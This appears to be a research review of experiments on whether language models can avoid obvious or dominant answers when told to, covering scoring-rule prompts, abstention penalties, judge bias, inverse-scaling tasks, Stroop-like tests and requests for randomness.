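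Some current models would do very well under a rule that rewards differences in meaning but badly under one that gives predictable answers zero. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as different from one another as possible and scores the distances between their meanings. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gave it to 55 models. GPT-5.4 ranked first, but at one temperature setting it included "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists and used only 98 different words across all 400 entries. Repeating a successful list doesn't lower the score because the task's scoring is fixed, but a predictor that had seen a few lists would predict "quasar" and nearly always be right.

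The same paper compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but reduced the number of different words across 40 lists from 296 to 97. The tuned models scored higher for unusual combinations of words, even though the words themselves had become easier to predict.

### How to word the instruction

Instructions to be unpredictable can ask for quite different behaviour.

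| Wording | Example | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Points | "Predictable answers score 0; good unexpected ones score 1." | Depends on who predicts |
| Plain instruction | "Do not give the most obvious answer." | Any acceptable answer except the dominant one |
| Be creative | "Give a creative answer." | Something original and good, with nothing ruled out |
| Be random | "Pick an acceptable answer at random." | Equal chances, including for the dominant answer |
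| Avoid what I expect | "Give an answer I won't expect." | A guess about one reader's expectations |

"Be random" is closest to the best policy against an adaptive predictor, but a model that follows it perfectly will sometimes give the predictable answer, "fonder", which would count as a mistake under a rule with a fixed predictor. "Avoid what I expect" is ambiguous in a different way, because a reader who has used chatbots a lot may expect the unusual answers they often give, such as "serendipity" when asked for a word.

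A points rule has to describe the predictor, or the model cannot work out what to do. For a fixed predictor, the prompt could read: "A program knows your usual answers to this request. You score 0 for the most common one and 1 for any other answer that fits." For an adaptive predictor, it could read: "A program has seen many answers you gave under these same instructions and will guess your next one. You score 0 if it guesses correctly or your answer does not fit, and 1 otherwise." A model that always gives the same uncommon but fitting answer, such as "colder", would score 1 every time under the first rule and 0 every time under the second.

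Some existing prompts make a similar distinction without mentioning points. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) used a neutral instruction to make the response "novel and appropriate for the task". A second version added that the response should stand out from others that might be generated for the same task. The addition nearly describes an adaptive predictor, because the competing responses would come from the same request. Both versions include the word "appropriate", which works as a brief acceptability test.

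*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) included "Avoid generic ideas" and "You are the most creative person" among its ten prompt versions. Only the first specifies what to avoid. If a model changes its answer after the second, it may be imitating how a creative person talks rather than avoiding anything in particular.

General encouragement can have little effect. In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues added "Think outside the box" to brainstorming prompts on 50 topics. For one model, this raised a diversity score from 0.64 to 0.67 and left relevance almost unchanged, above 0.99. Using 50 different phrases of this kind, one per run, raised diversity to 0.81 but lowered relevance to about 0.86. Because changing the phrase adds variety from outside the model, this result is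 weak evidence of whether the model can produce that variety itself when it reads the same rule every time.

In a standard creativity test, psychologists ask people for as many uses as possible for an object such as a knife. *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load* explains that researchers have criticised this instruction because participants may not know whether to aim for many ideas or creative ones. People who are told explicitly to be creative tend to give fewer but more original ideas, which psychologists call the be-creative effect. The effect shows that a short instruction can change people's goal, but it does not show that they become harder to predict, because a group told to be creative could converge on the same clever use.

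### Whether models respond to stated points

Most of the evidence on stated scoring rules comes from question answering, where the prompt sets points for right answers, a penalty for wrong ones and usually zero for declining to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ, a model that is right with probability c has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ for answering, so it should answer only when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

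Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models from 2024 multiple-choice questions and stated the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. They also told the models to "score as high as possible". In the most extreme version, a correct answer or a refusal scored zero and a wrong answer lost a point. Refusing was always the best choice, yet on difficult science questions the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the questions with a simple gamble on four boxes, scored the same way, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

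The models could therefore choose according to the points when that was their only task, but mostly failed when they also had to answer a question. Wu and colleagues split the task into separate requests for an answer, a confidence estimate and a decision. When a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt hardly helped. Even with separate requests, the models scored worse than if they had refused every question, which would have earned zero.

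Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty over a much wider range, up to 100, and found that the share of questions models declined stayed nearly flat. Their models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. An added instruction to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The models' stated confidence did contain useful information, however. When the researchers applied the λ/(1 + λ) threshold to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence themselves, its average score on a very difficult exam rose from −0.69 to almost zero. (These scores divide out the size of the penalty.)

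Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found much the same with 11 frontier models of the time. They stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for wrong answers to school mathematics, medical and science questions. The models typically declined to answer fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

Later work suggests that models respond to stated points to some extent, whereas the results above suggest that they ignore them. Kalai and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) proposed a rule in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns a stated amount t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four frontier models it tested declined more often as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 all four scored less than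 they would have by declining every question.

Moon used the same rule to separate the effect of the points from that of the surrounding wording. The main experiment covered 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, they declined to answer 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Without the line, the same change in t lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

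Rewording the rule also mattered more than changing the threshold. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases led to rates of 35% and 10%, and permitting the model to abstain, with no threshold, led to 55%. A researcher who tested only one wording could easily have attributed an effect of the phrasing to the points. The word "unexpected" in the proverb prompt could mislead an experimenter in the same way.

Results on current models are better but mixed. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some of which described a physically impossible beam load or disk speed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems even though the prompt did not warn of them. Opus 5 rejected only 9 of 18 impossible disks and 1 of 20 impossible beams. It accepted no impossible disks when the prompt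 stated a confidence target. Because this result compares prompts with and without a target, it does not show that Opus 5 would respond to a higher or lower one.

Yang and Wang also found that Opus 5 rejected every impossible design when asked only whether it was feasible, including designs it accepted when asked for a full solution. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with their gamble in much older models, which made the right decision when it was the only task but not when it was part of a larger one. Clearer wording about when to decline helped on the original beams but not consistently on new problems.

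A rule against predictable answers is probably easier for a model to follow than a penalty for errors. Responding correctly to a penalty requires the model to estimate how likely it is to be right about something it may not know, whereas avoiding "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow" only requires it to recognise a familiar phrase and produce another ending. The studies of penalties are therefore weak evidence that models would fail at the proverb. They are better evidence that changing the number of points may have little effect, even on a model that avoids the obvious answer.

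Points may not motivate a model at all. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) think it is hard to give a model credible incentives, so they assume nothing about what it values.

### Being told about points and being trained on them

Telling a model about points adds text to its prompt but does not change its weights, and the model receives no points afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a program scores many of the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The prompt does not need to mention the points.

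Mohamadi and colleagues tested both approaches. Stated penalties had little effect. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined. With λ = 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With λ = 20, it declined every puzzle.

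They also trained one model on several penalties and stated the relevant one in each prompt. The model declined slightly more often when the stated penalty was higher, but it did not match the models trained for a single penalty. It is evidently easier to train a model for one scoring rule than to train it to adjust to the rule stated in the prompt.

Moon reached a similar result with OLMo 3 7B, which was trained to decline at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should have answered more questions at 0.3, a threshold it wasn't trained on, than at 0.5, but it answered 17% at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. The learned behaviour was also sensitive to the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 93%.

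Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026) compared four kinds of reinforcement learning on factual questions with Qwen3-14B. In three, the reward depended on the threshold stated in the prompt. In the fourth, the prompts still stated different thresholds, but the reward always used 0.75. If training taught the model to use the stated threshold, rewards that matched it should have worked better, but the comparison did not establish that they did. Each run used only 504 questions, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues had 80,000 training puzzles, so more training might have given a different result.

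What a model learned from training on the predictability rule would depend heavily on the predictor. If the predictor stayed fixed, the model could learn to score well by always answering "colder" instead of "fonder". If the experimenter kept updating the predictor with the model's latest answers, "colder" would stop earning points once it became common, and training would push the model towards a more even spread of answers. Either result would show what the reward had taught the model. To test whether a model can read an unfamiliar rule and deliberately avoid the dominant answer, the experimenter has to state the rule in the prompt and use a model that was not trained on it.

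### Checking the judge

In large experiments, another language model usually decides which answers are acceptable. If that model marks unfamiliar answers as wrong, it penalizes the answers the rule is supposed to reward.

Luo and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-4o, which they used to rate whether ideas were relevant to a request. When the request was for world history book topics, GPT-4o rated medieval Church funerary practices as relevant but Tibetan sky burials as only partially relevant. Human judges also rated 500 of the responses. GPT-4o had marked 108 of these as partially relevant, and a majority of the human judges considered 77% of those 108 fully relevant. GPT-4o's ratings were too strict, but the 77% figure combines familiar and unfamiliar topics, so it does not by itself show that unfamiliarity was the reason.

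The effect may be larger in reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences. Luo and colleagues report that one such model scored the Enlightenment in Europe 10 out of 10 as a history topic and sky burial in Tibet 2 out of 10. These are selected examples, but according to Parikh, Jiang and colleagues showed more broadly that both judges and reward models prefer the most common outputs.

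Not every judge has that bias. *BiasScope* (2026), which automatically searches for biases in model judges, reports a "novelty bias" in Qwen3-8B, which tends to favour unconventional ideas even when practical ones would work better. That judge might too easily accept a strange but poor ending to the proverb. An experimenter therefore has to measure the direction of the bias for the particular judge and task.

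Using several judges does not solve the problem if they apply different standards. Zou and Xu measured agreement between their judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found only 0.27. Replacing their six-point scale with a three-point one hardly changed alpha, so they conclude that the judges disagreed about the criteria themselves. They suggest anchoring the judges with human ratings.

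Agreement can also depend on how ratings are grouped. In Luo and colleagues' check, GPT-4o matched the human majority on 80% of responses with three levels of relevance, and on 97% when "partially relevant" and "relevant" were combined. This supports using a yes-or-no test of whether an answer fits, and measuring surprise separately with the predictor.

A judge can agree with people about nearly all answers and still be seriously biased against unusual ones. Suppose it rates 1,000 answers, of which 50 are very unusual but acceptable. If it wrongly rejects 25 of those and is right about everything else, it agrees with people 97.5% of the time. But a model that gave only such unusual answers would lose half its points.

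To check whether the judge is biased against unusual answers, the experimenter can sample answers from each range of surprisal, including plenty of rare ones, and have people rate them without knowing which model gave them or how the judge rated them. The experimenter then compares the judge's pass rate with people's within each range. If people accept common and rare answers equally often but the judge accepts rare ones less often, the judge is biased. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) used a related method on pairs of answers, comparing how strongly a judge preferred one answer with how improbable each answer's text was under the judge model.

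It also helps to check replies on which two graders disagree, because these show much more clearly than a random sample which grader to trust. Moon compared two automatic graders, a language model and a simple text-matching program, with human labels on replies to factual questions. On 240 randomly chosen replies, which show how often each grader is wrong, the language model agreed with the labels 97% of the time and the program 84%. On 60 replies where the two graders disagreed, the language model matched the labels 87% of the time and the program 10%.

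## Whether models drop the dominant answer when told to

No published experiment appears to give a model a prompt with one obvious completion and also tell it that predictable answers score zero. The story test by Zou and Xu comes closest, but an obvious answer can still earn half the maximum score there, so the test doesn't show what a model does when the obvious answer earns nothing.

Several other studies share part of this design. In each, something such as a memorised phrase, a pattern in the prompt or a habit from training makes one response much more probable than the rest, and the model is told to give a different one. None of the studies offers the model points for doing so. Most specify which response to give, so the model does not have to find a good alternative itself, whereas it must when completing "Absence makes the heart grow ..."

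### Early results from 2022 and 2023

McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. Besides Memo Trap, the altered-quotation task, two other winning entries required models to produce an improbable continuation.

One of them, Pattern Match Suppression, asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", and supplies the first five, "A, B, A, B, A,". The intended sixth symbol is another A. Whichever of A and B the model gives the higher probability counts as its answer, so random guessing would score 50%. Among the larger models, only GPT-4 and some GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated responses scored above zero. Most of the smallest models succeeded occasionally, possibly because they were worse at picking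 up the alternating pattern.

A model that prefers B every time scores zero, even if the instruction had some effect. As in the example of Mary and the shovel, an instruction can make the expected answer much less probable while leaving it the most probable one, and the contest's score would not reflect that change.

The task also leaves the required ending vague, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. C or 7 would be at least as unexpected as a second A, but the scoring covers only A and B. Still, contract workers who checked a sample of at least 50 examples agreed with the intended answer every time.

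On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. However, the scoring can mark a model wrong for starting a valid answer, which matters for any experiment on proverbs. A model told to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" could favour "fonder" as the start of "fonder and the suitcase heavy", which obeys the instruction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest adding a full stop to each option, so that choosing "fonder" means ending the sentence there.

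Resisting Correction, the other relevant winner, asks a model to copy a sentence exactly, including a small error such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones more often corrected it. This trend was stronger in two families of models fine-tuned on human ratings. The task needs no creativity and has only one right answer, so the difficulty comes from the improbable word itself. McCoy and colleagues' results on reversing word sequences also suggest a bias toward probable words.

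Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the prize tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM model. Accuracy on Memo Trap fell from 55% for the smallest to 31% for the second largest, then partly recovered to 40% for the largest, which was still below chance. They also put one solved example in the prompt, with and without written reasoning. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored as follows:

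| Task | Instruction only | One example, different each time | One fixed example | Same fixed example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.1% | 24.4% | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Memo Trap | 40.2% | 57.8% | 65.9% | 82.5% |
| Resisting Correction | 82.7% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.1% |

An example helped on all three tasks, but on Pattern Match Suppression the gain depended on the example used. The fixed example was a run of six asterisks followed by five "@" signs, where the unexpected ending was an asterisk. It is quite unlike "A, B, A, B, A," and raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The varying examples came from the contest's own data, which paired each question with another chosen at random from the same task. They may have resembled the question more often, which would make them easier to imitate. An example also clarifies what "unexpectedly" means, so some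 of the improvement could come from understanding the task better rather than from avoiding the pattern.

The reasoning column also needs care because Wei and colleagues scored the answer the model wrote there, but compared the probabilities of the two options in the other columns. Scores with reasoning also did not always rise with model size. On Pattern Match Suppression, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 87% with reasoning, while the largest scored 52%.

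These models are at least three years old, but Rana's 2026 test with forbidden words showed that the problem persisted in small models.

### When the conversation already contains the other answer

A proverb is dominant because of the model's training text. A response can also become dominant through repetition in the conversation, and an experimenter can precisely control the number of repetitions.

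*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests whether models follow an instruction as the number of such repetitions grows. In the simplest version, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The conversation then shows a series of factual questions, each answered "EU". The researchers wrote these answers, but they appear in the transcript as the model's own. The researchers then ask a new question and record whether the model answers "USA" or "EU". They used 12 conversation lengths, from 1 to 50 pre-written answers, with 35 sets of questions at each length and greedy decoding.

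The researchers tested 13 models on 13 instructions and three of the models on three more. Of the first 13 instructions, five required a fixed word or phrase. The other eight required a full response of a certain kind, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier answers were in French, or code in JavaScript when the earlier code was in Python.

| Model | Fixed phrase: average compliance | Pre-written answers at which compliance reached 50% or lower | Full response: average compliance |
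|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% |
| Mean of all 13 models | 27% | 7 | 43% |

The spread from 1% to 99% is large for such a simple instruction, and general ability explains little of it. Compliance with the fixed-phrase instructions had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, did best by a wide margin, and Camassa and Shiller do not know why. The averages depend on the conversation lengths they chose, half of which were eight pre-written answers or fewer. A model that averages 50% might comply almost always in short conversations and almost never in long ones.

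Each added pre-written answer also moves the instruction further back in the conversation, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of repetition from that of distance. The follow-up tests suggest that repetition matters more, at least for GPT-5.2. It complied 94% of the time when told to write one to three sentences about animals after earlier answers about geography, and 79% of the time when the topics were reversed. The earlier answers in these tests were longer than "EU", so the instruction was further away, but compliance was still far higher than the 10% for the fixed word.

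Camassa and Shiller attribute the difference to the variety of the answers. Unlike fixed phrases, full responses vary from turn to turn, and most of them require the model to read the question. The sentences about animals and geography varied but had nothing to do with the questions. In another follow-up, the model had to read each question to classify it as "science" or "humanities", but the pre-written answers were all "economics". GPT-5.2 complied only 17% of the time, so identical one-word answers are apparently easy to copy even when the model has to read the question to find the right one.

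That explanation fits two of the three models in the follow-up. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, with 99% compliance for the fixed word and only 73% and 51% for the varied sentences. Camassa and Shiller attribute this exception to the model already being near maximum compliance, but that cannot explain why its compliance fell.

Camassa and Shiller also warned six models that the earlier answers were artificial and would stop at some point. Compliance rose in five of the six, with the largest gain in Gemma-3 12B, from 14% to 54%. In Llama 3.3 it fell from 100% to 52%. The average gain was 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −25 to 41, so the test doesn't show whether the warning typically helps. Chance alone is unlikely to explain Llama's 48-point fall, because the figure is an average over many conversation lengths, though Camassa and Shiller suspect the fall is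 noise from a small sample of 15 trials per setting.

An experiment on proverbs could create the same pressure by accident. If a model first completes 20 proverbs normally, to establish the baseline, and then receives the scoring rule in the same conversation, its context already contains 20 of its own conventional answers. The rule would be recent, unlike Camassa and Shiller's instruction, but a failure could still reflect the earlier answers rather than the high probability of "fonder". This is another reason to start a new conversation for each proverb.

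### Habits from training

The content of an instruction also affected whether models followed it. The models Camassa and Shiller tested complied 32% of the time when the required phrase was "I love being helpful" and the earlier answers said "I hate being helpful", but 18% of the time when the phrases were swapped. The same test with "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat" gave 33% compliance when the true statement was required and 23% when the false one was. A few models accounted for nearly all of these differences. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that agreed with its training 87% of the time and those that did not 6% of the time, while Llama 3.3 followed both kinds at nearly the same rate.

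In the swapped versions, training and the earlier answers favour the same phrase, so the instruction has to overcome both. The effect was much less consistent when models wrote full responses. When models were told to work either a liking or a dislike of helpfulness into their answers, GPT-5.2 complied 48 percentage points more often if told to express the liking, but Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, complied 51 points more often if told to express the dislike.

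Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, tested trained habits without any contrary examples. They listed conventions that developers usually follow when writing example responses for fine-tuning, such as correct answers, readable formatting and commented code, and wrote instructions that require the opposite. The test has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models score the responses, and after some tuning their scores matched human experts' 98% of the time.

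The best of the models, all from 2025, followed roughly three quarters of the instructions. In English, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, GPT-5 74% and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning 67%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored 50%. Models that follow ordinary instructions well did not always do well here. Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test with conventional instructions, but outside the top ten on this one.

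One type of question resembles the proverb experiment because it asks for a deliberately wrong answer, so the model must avoid the correct answer and find a replacement. Scores on the English questions ranged from 14% for a small Qwen3 model to 94% for o3-mini. Claude Opus 4 scored 90% and GPT-4.1 only 31%. The low scores may overstate how hard it is to avoid "fonder", however. Developers train models not to state falsehoods, so a model might resist giving a wrong answer even if it could easily produce one, whereas "colder" is an unusual ending but not a false statement.

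Some habits were much easier to break than others. The version of Qwen3-235B that scored 22% on deliberately wrong answers scored 85% when told to write code without comments. Leaving out comments removes something from a normal response, whereas a wrong answer has to replace the most probable content. The proverb is more like the wrong answer in this respect.

The post-training stages that make some answers more typical of a model can also help it depart from a pattern when a user asks. Camassa and Shiller compared three stages of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model. After supervised fine-tuning, it complied with 4% of the fixed-phrase instructions and 4% of the full-response instructions. Preference training raised these figures to 11% and 22%, and a further stage of reinforcement learning did not improve them.

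### Tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists have long studied how people hold back an automatic response. In the Stroop test, people see colour words in mismatched ink, such as "BLUE" in red, and must name the ink colour. Because reading is so practised, the word comes to mind first. People are slower on mismatched words than on matching ones but remain accurate, even with long lists.

In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave this test to language models that accept images. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026. According to the journal's news release, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named the ink color of mismatched words correctly 91% of the time in lists of 5 words, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to 20 words, then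 dropped to 24% at 40. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell close to zero.

Results from other conditions in the study suggest that the models' errors on longer lists did not arise simply because longer lists are harder to read from an image. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports near-perfect word reading and excellent colour naming when word and ink matched. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that colour naming was also nearly perfect for strings of X's. The models could evidently see the colours, but when a word named a different colour from its ink, they read out the word instead of naming the ink.

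GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. The news release reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025, but gives no figures. Even these newer results predate the strongest models of late 2026.

List length matters for the proverb because researchers often put many items in one prompt to save money. A model that avoids "fonder" when it sees one proverb might start giving the usual endings halfway through a list of 40. Such a model can apply the rule but doesn't keep applying it. Recognising the task does not prevent such failures. When the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet a list of ten mismatched words with no instructions, it identified the Stroop test and listed the words and their colours, but got three of the ten wrong.

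de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, used a text-only relative of the Stroop test called the flanker task. The prompt assigns X and C to one response and B and V to another, and asks about the middle letter of a string. In "BBCBB", the surrounding letters call for the wrong response. Six open models from 2024, answering without reasoning, were almost perfect when all the letters called for the same response. They were right only about 40% to 60% of the time when the letters conflicted, compared with 93% to 96% for people.

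This result is weaker evidence than it looks that the models failed to hold back a response. They scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, whereas a model that always followed the surrounding letters would score near zero. De Langis and colleagues note that the models may have had trouble identifying the centre letter, which could easily happen if a model reads several letters as one token.

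The human test most like the proverb experiment is the Hayling test, which neuropsychologists use to assess patients with frontal lobe damage. An examiner reads out sentences with the last word missing. In the first part, people supply the obvious word as fast as they can. In the second, they must supply a word unrelated to the sentence. For "The baby's face puckered when she ate something ...", "sour" would be correct in the first part but an error in the second, where "Tuesday" would be acceptable. The two parts correspond roughly to the baseline and instructed conditions of the proverb experiment, although the Hayling test uses different sentences in each part.

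The Hayling test, however, rewards answers that make no sense, while the scoring rule requires acceptable ones. "Salty" would be an excellent answer under the scoring rule, but the Hayling test would count it as at least a partial error because it is connected with the sentence. "Tuesday" would earn nothing under the scoring rule because it makes no sense. The scoring rule is harder in this respect, because the model has to stay close to the sentence's meaning while avoiding the word that the meaning most strongly suggests.

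Requiring a nonsensical answer also allows a shortcut. Some people prepare for the Hayling test by choosing a word before they hear the sentence, such as the name of an object in the room. They then have little to suppress when the obvious word comes to mind. A language model could do the same by answering "Tuesday" every time. Requiring an answer that fits the sentence mostly prevents this, because few words fit every sentence.

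Examiners record how long people take to answer, and slower answers reveal effort even when they are correct. Response time doesn't reveal effort in a model's one-word answer, because a model spends about the same amount of computation on each token. The nearest substitutes are the probability the model still assigns to the obvious word and, for models that reason first, the length and content of the reasoning.

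### Room to reason

Reasoning before answering produced some of the largest improvements in these studies. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, it raised GPT-5.2's compliance from 17% to 64% for fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% for full responses. Hermes-4 70B almost always copied the earlier answers when reasoning was off, but turning it on raised compliance from 2% to 68% for fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% for full responses. Both results compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so they are stronger evidence than a comparison between different models.

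Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for trained habits. They ran one ByteDance model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, in several modes, and in both languages it did best with reasoning turned on. They suggest that a model can use the reasoning trace to work out what an odd instruction means, draft a response and check the draft before answering. A model that gives a one-word answer without reasoning can't do any of this and has to make the new word the most probable one in a single computation.

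Reasoning did not help on every task. One type of question in Inverse IFEval requires a model to point out that the question is faulty. On the English questions of this type, the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning scored 35%, and the version with reasoning scored 6%. The 2025 rerun of Memo Trap on reasoning models also gave mixed results.

In some of its reasoning traces, Hermes-4 reasons about an instruction and still doesn't follow it. In one, the model wrote that the user wanted "USA", called the earlier "EU" answers a mistake, and concluded that it should answer "USA", but then answered "EU". In another, 43 earlier answers were in French although the user had asked for Russian, and the model concluded that the user must have meant French. That was wrong, but a person who joined such a conversation might also wonder whether the instruction still applied. Only the "EU" trace looks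 like a failure to carry out a decision, so counting both as failures to resist the pattern would hide this difference.

Patel objects to reasoning on other grounds. Models that wrote and ran code tended to solve the Stroop test perfectly, but Patel told Dolan that reasoning and code avoid the test, much as a person could by blurring their vision until the words were unreadable. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how well a model suppresses a response within a single computation. It matters less if the aim is to learn whether a model can avoid "fonder" when the rule calls for it, since a model that considers "fonder" and rejects it has still avoided it. An experimenter interested in both can run the prompt with reasoning on and off and report the results separately.

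In Parikh's census, where nothing in the prompt discouraged the common answer, reasoning made answers more conventional. So reasoning doesn't inherently favour unusual answers, and in the studies above it probably helped because models used it to apply the instruction. It could therefore help much less when the rule is vague.

These results give good reason to expect that a large current model would nearly always avoid "fonder" when given a single proverb in a new conversation, with a clear rule and reasoning switched on. None of them tested that case directly. Models mostly failed when they had to give a short answer at once, when the conversation had already repeated the answer they were told to avoid, when training favoured that answer for reasons beyond familiarity, or when they had to keep applying the instruction over a long list. If every model succeeds, an experimenter could add these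 conditions one at a time to see which models keep succeeding longest.

Adding a question about the model's intentions to the same conversation would be a mistake, because it can change how often the model complies. When Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction, compliance with the fixed phrases rose from 10% to 33% in GPT-5.2 and fell from 41% to 14% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The predictions could also be far off. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in only 14% of cases but followed it in 93%.

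## Whether the replacement answer is itself predictable

A model that always completes "Absence makes the heart grow" with "colder" instead of "fonder" beats a predictor that always guesses "fonder", but it scores zero against one that has learned to expect "colder". The most common answer a model gives when asked to be unusual is its second-order mode. If the model gives that answer often, the scoring rule only replaces one predictable answer with another.

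### Unusual answers that models share

To test whether replacement answers also cluster, Parikh added the word "unusual" to a census prompt that asked for a fruit. The 44 models in an earlier version of the census then named 12 different fruits, up from 4 without the word. But "durian" made up 44% of the answers and "rambutan" 34%, and the top three fruits together accounted for 84%.

The models score 0.56 on average against an adaptive predictor that uses these shares and guesses "durian". A second guess lowers the score to 0.22, and a third to 0.16. If the models had spread their answers evenly over the same 12 fruits, they would have scored 0.92 against one guess and 0.75 against three.

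The figure of 0.56 is probably too high for a typical single model, because the percentages pool 44 models. If some models always answered "durian" and the others always answered "rambutan", a predictor given the model's identity would be right every time. Separate figures for each model can only help the predictor, so the average score against a predictor that uses them cannot be above 0.56.

Models also tend to agree on a replacement when they avoid the usual answer without being asked to. In the full census, "Tesla" made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison, "mustard" 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and "mango" 77% of the fruits other than apple. Some of these figures rest on few models. For vegetables, only about 66 of the 828 answers were something other than "carrot", and nine models could have produced them all, since each model answered up to eight times.

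Models differ in how often they replace the most popular answer with another common one. Parikh took each model's distinct answers other than the most popular one and counted how many ranked second or third in the pool. The share was 82% for Claude Opus 4.5, 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 18% for Phi-4. A predictor that had seen only other models' answers would therefore predict Opus 4.5's replacement answers far better than Phi-4's. Some of Phi-4's rare answers were wrong, however.

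A model that avoids its most common answer may not switch to its second most common one. For fruit, "mango" is second to "apple" in the baseline, but "durian" is the most common answer when the prompt asks for something unusual. A predictor that removed "apple" from the baseline distribution and guessed the next most common fruit would usually be wrong. To predict answers under the scoring rule, it needs samples collected under that rule.

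### Requests for randomness

If a model could choose at random among acceptable answers when asked, it would reach the best possible score against an adaptive predictor. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested how close models come to choosing at random. It compared the base version of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions of each size.

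Each model first gave 1,500 answers to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base models' answers. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. Every 70-billion-parameter version gave less evenly spread answers than its smaller counterpart.

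When the prompt asked for ten numbers at once, the overall frequencies became more even, but the post-trained models achieved this partly by avoiding repeats. Their sequences most often contained no repeated number. A truly random sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 10 typically has three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. After nine different numbers, only two are unused, so if the model keeps avoiding repeats, a predictor can guess the tenth correctly half the time instead of one time in eleven.

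Two games tested the models against an opponent that had access to their probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent played the move that beats the model's most probable move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the model's most probable hiding place. The model lost a round exactly when it made its most probable choice, so the loss rate measures how predictable the model was.

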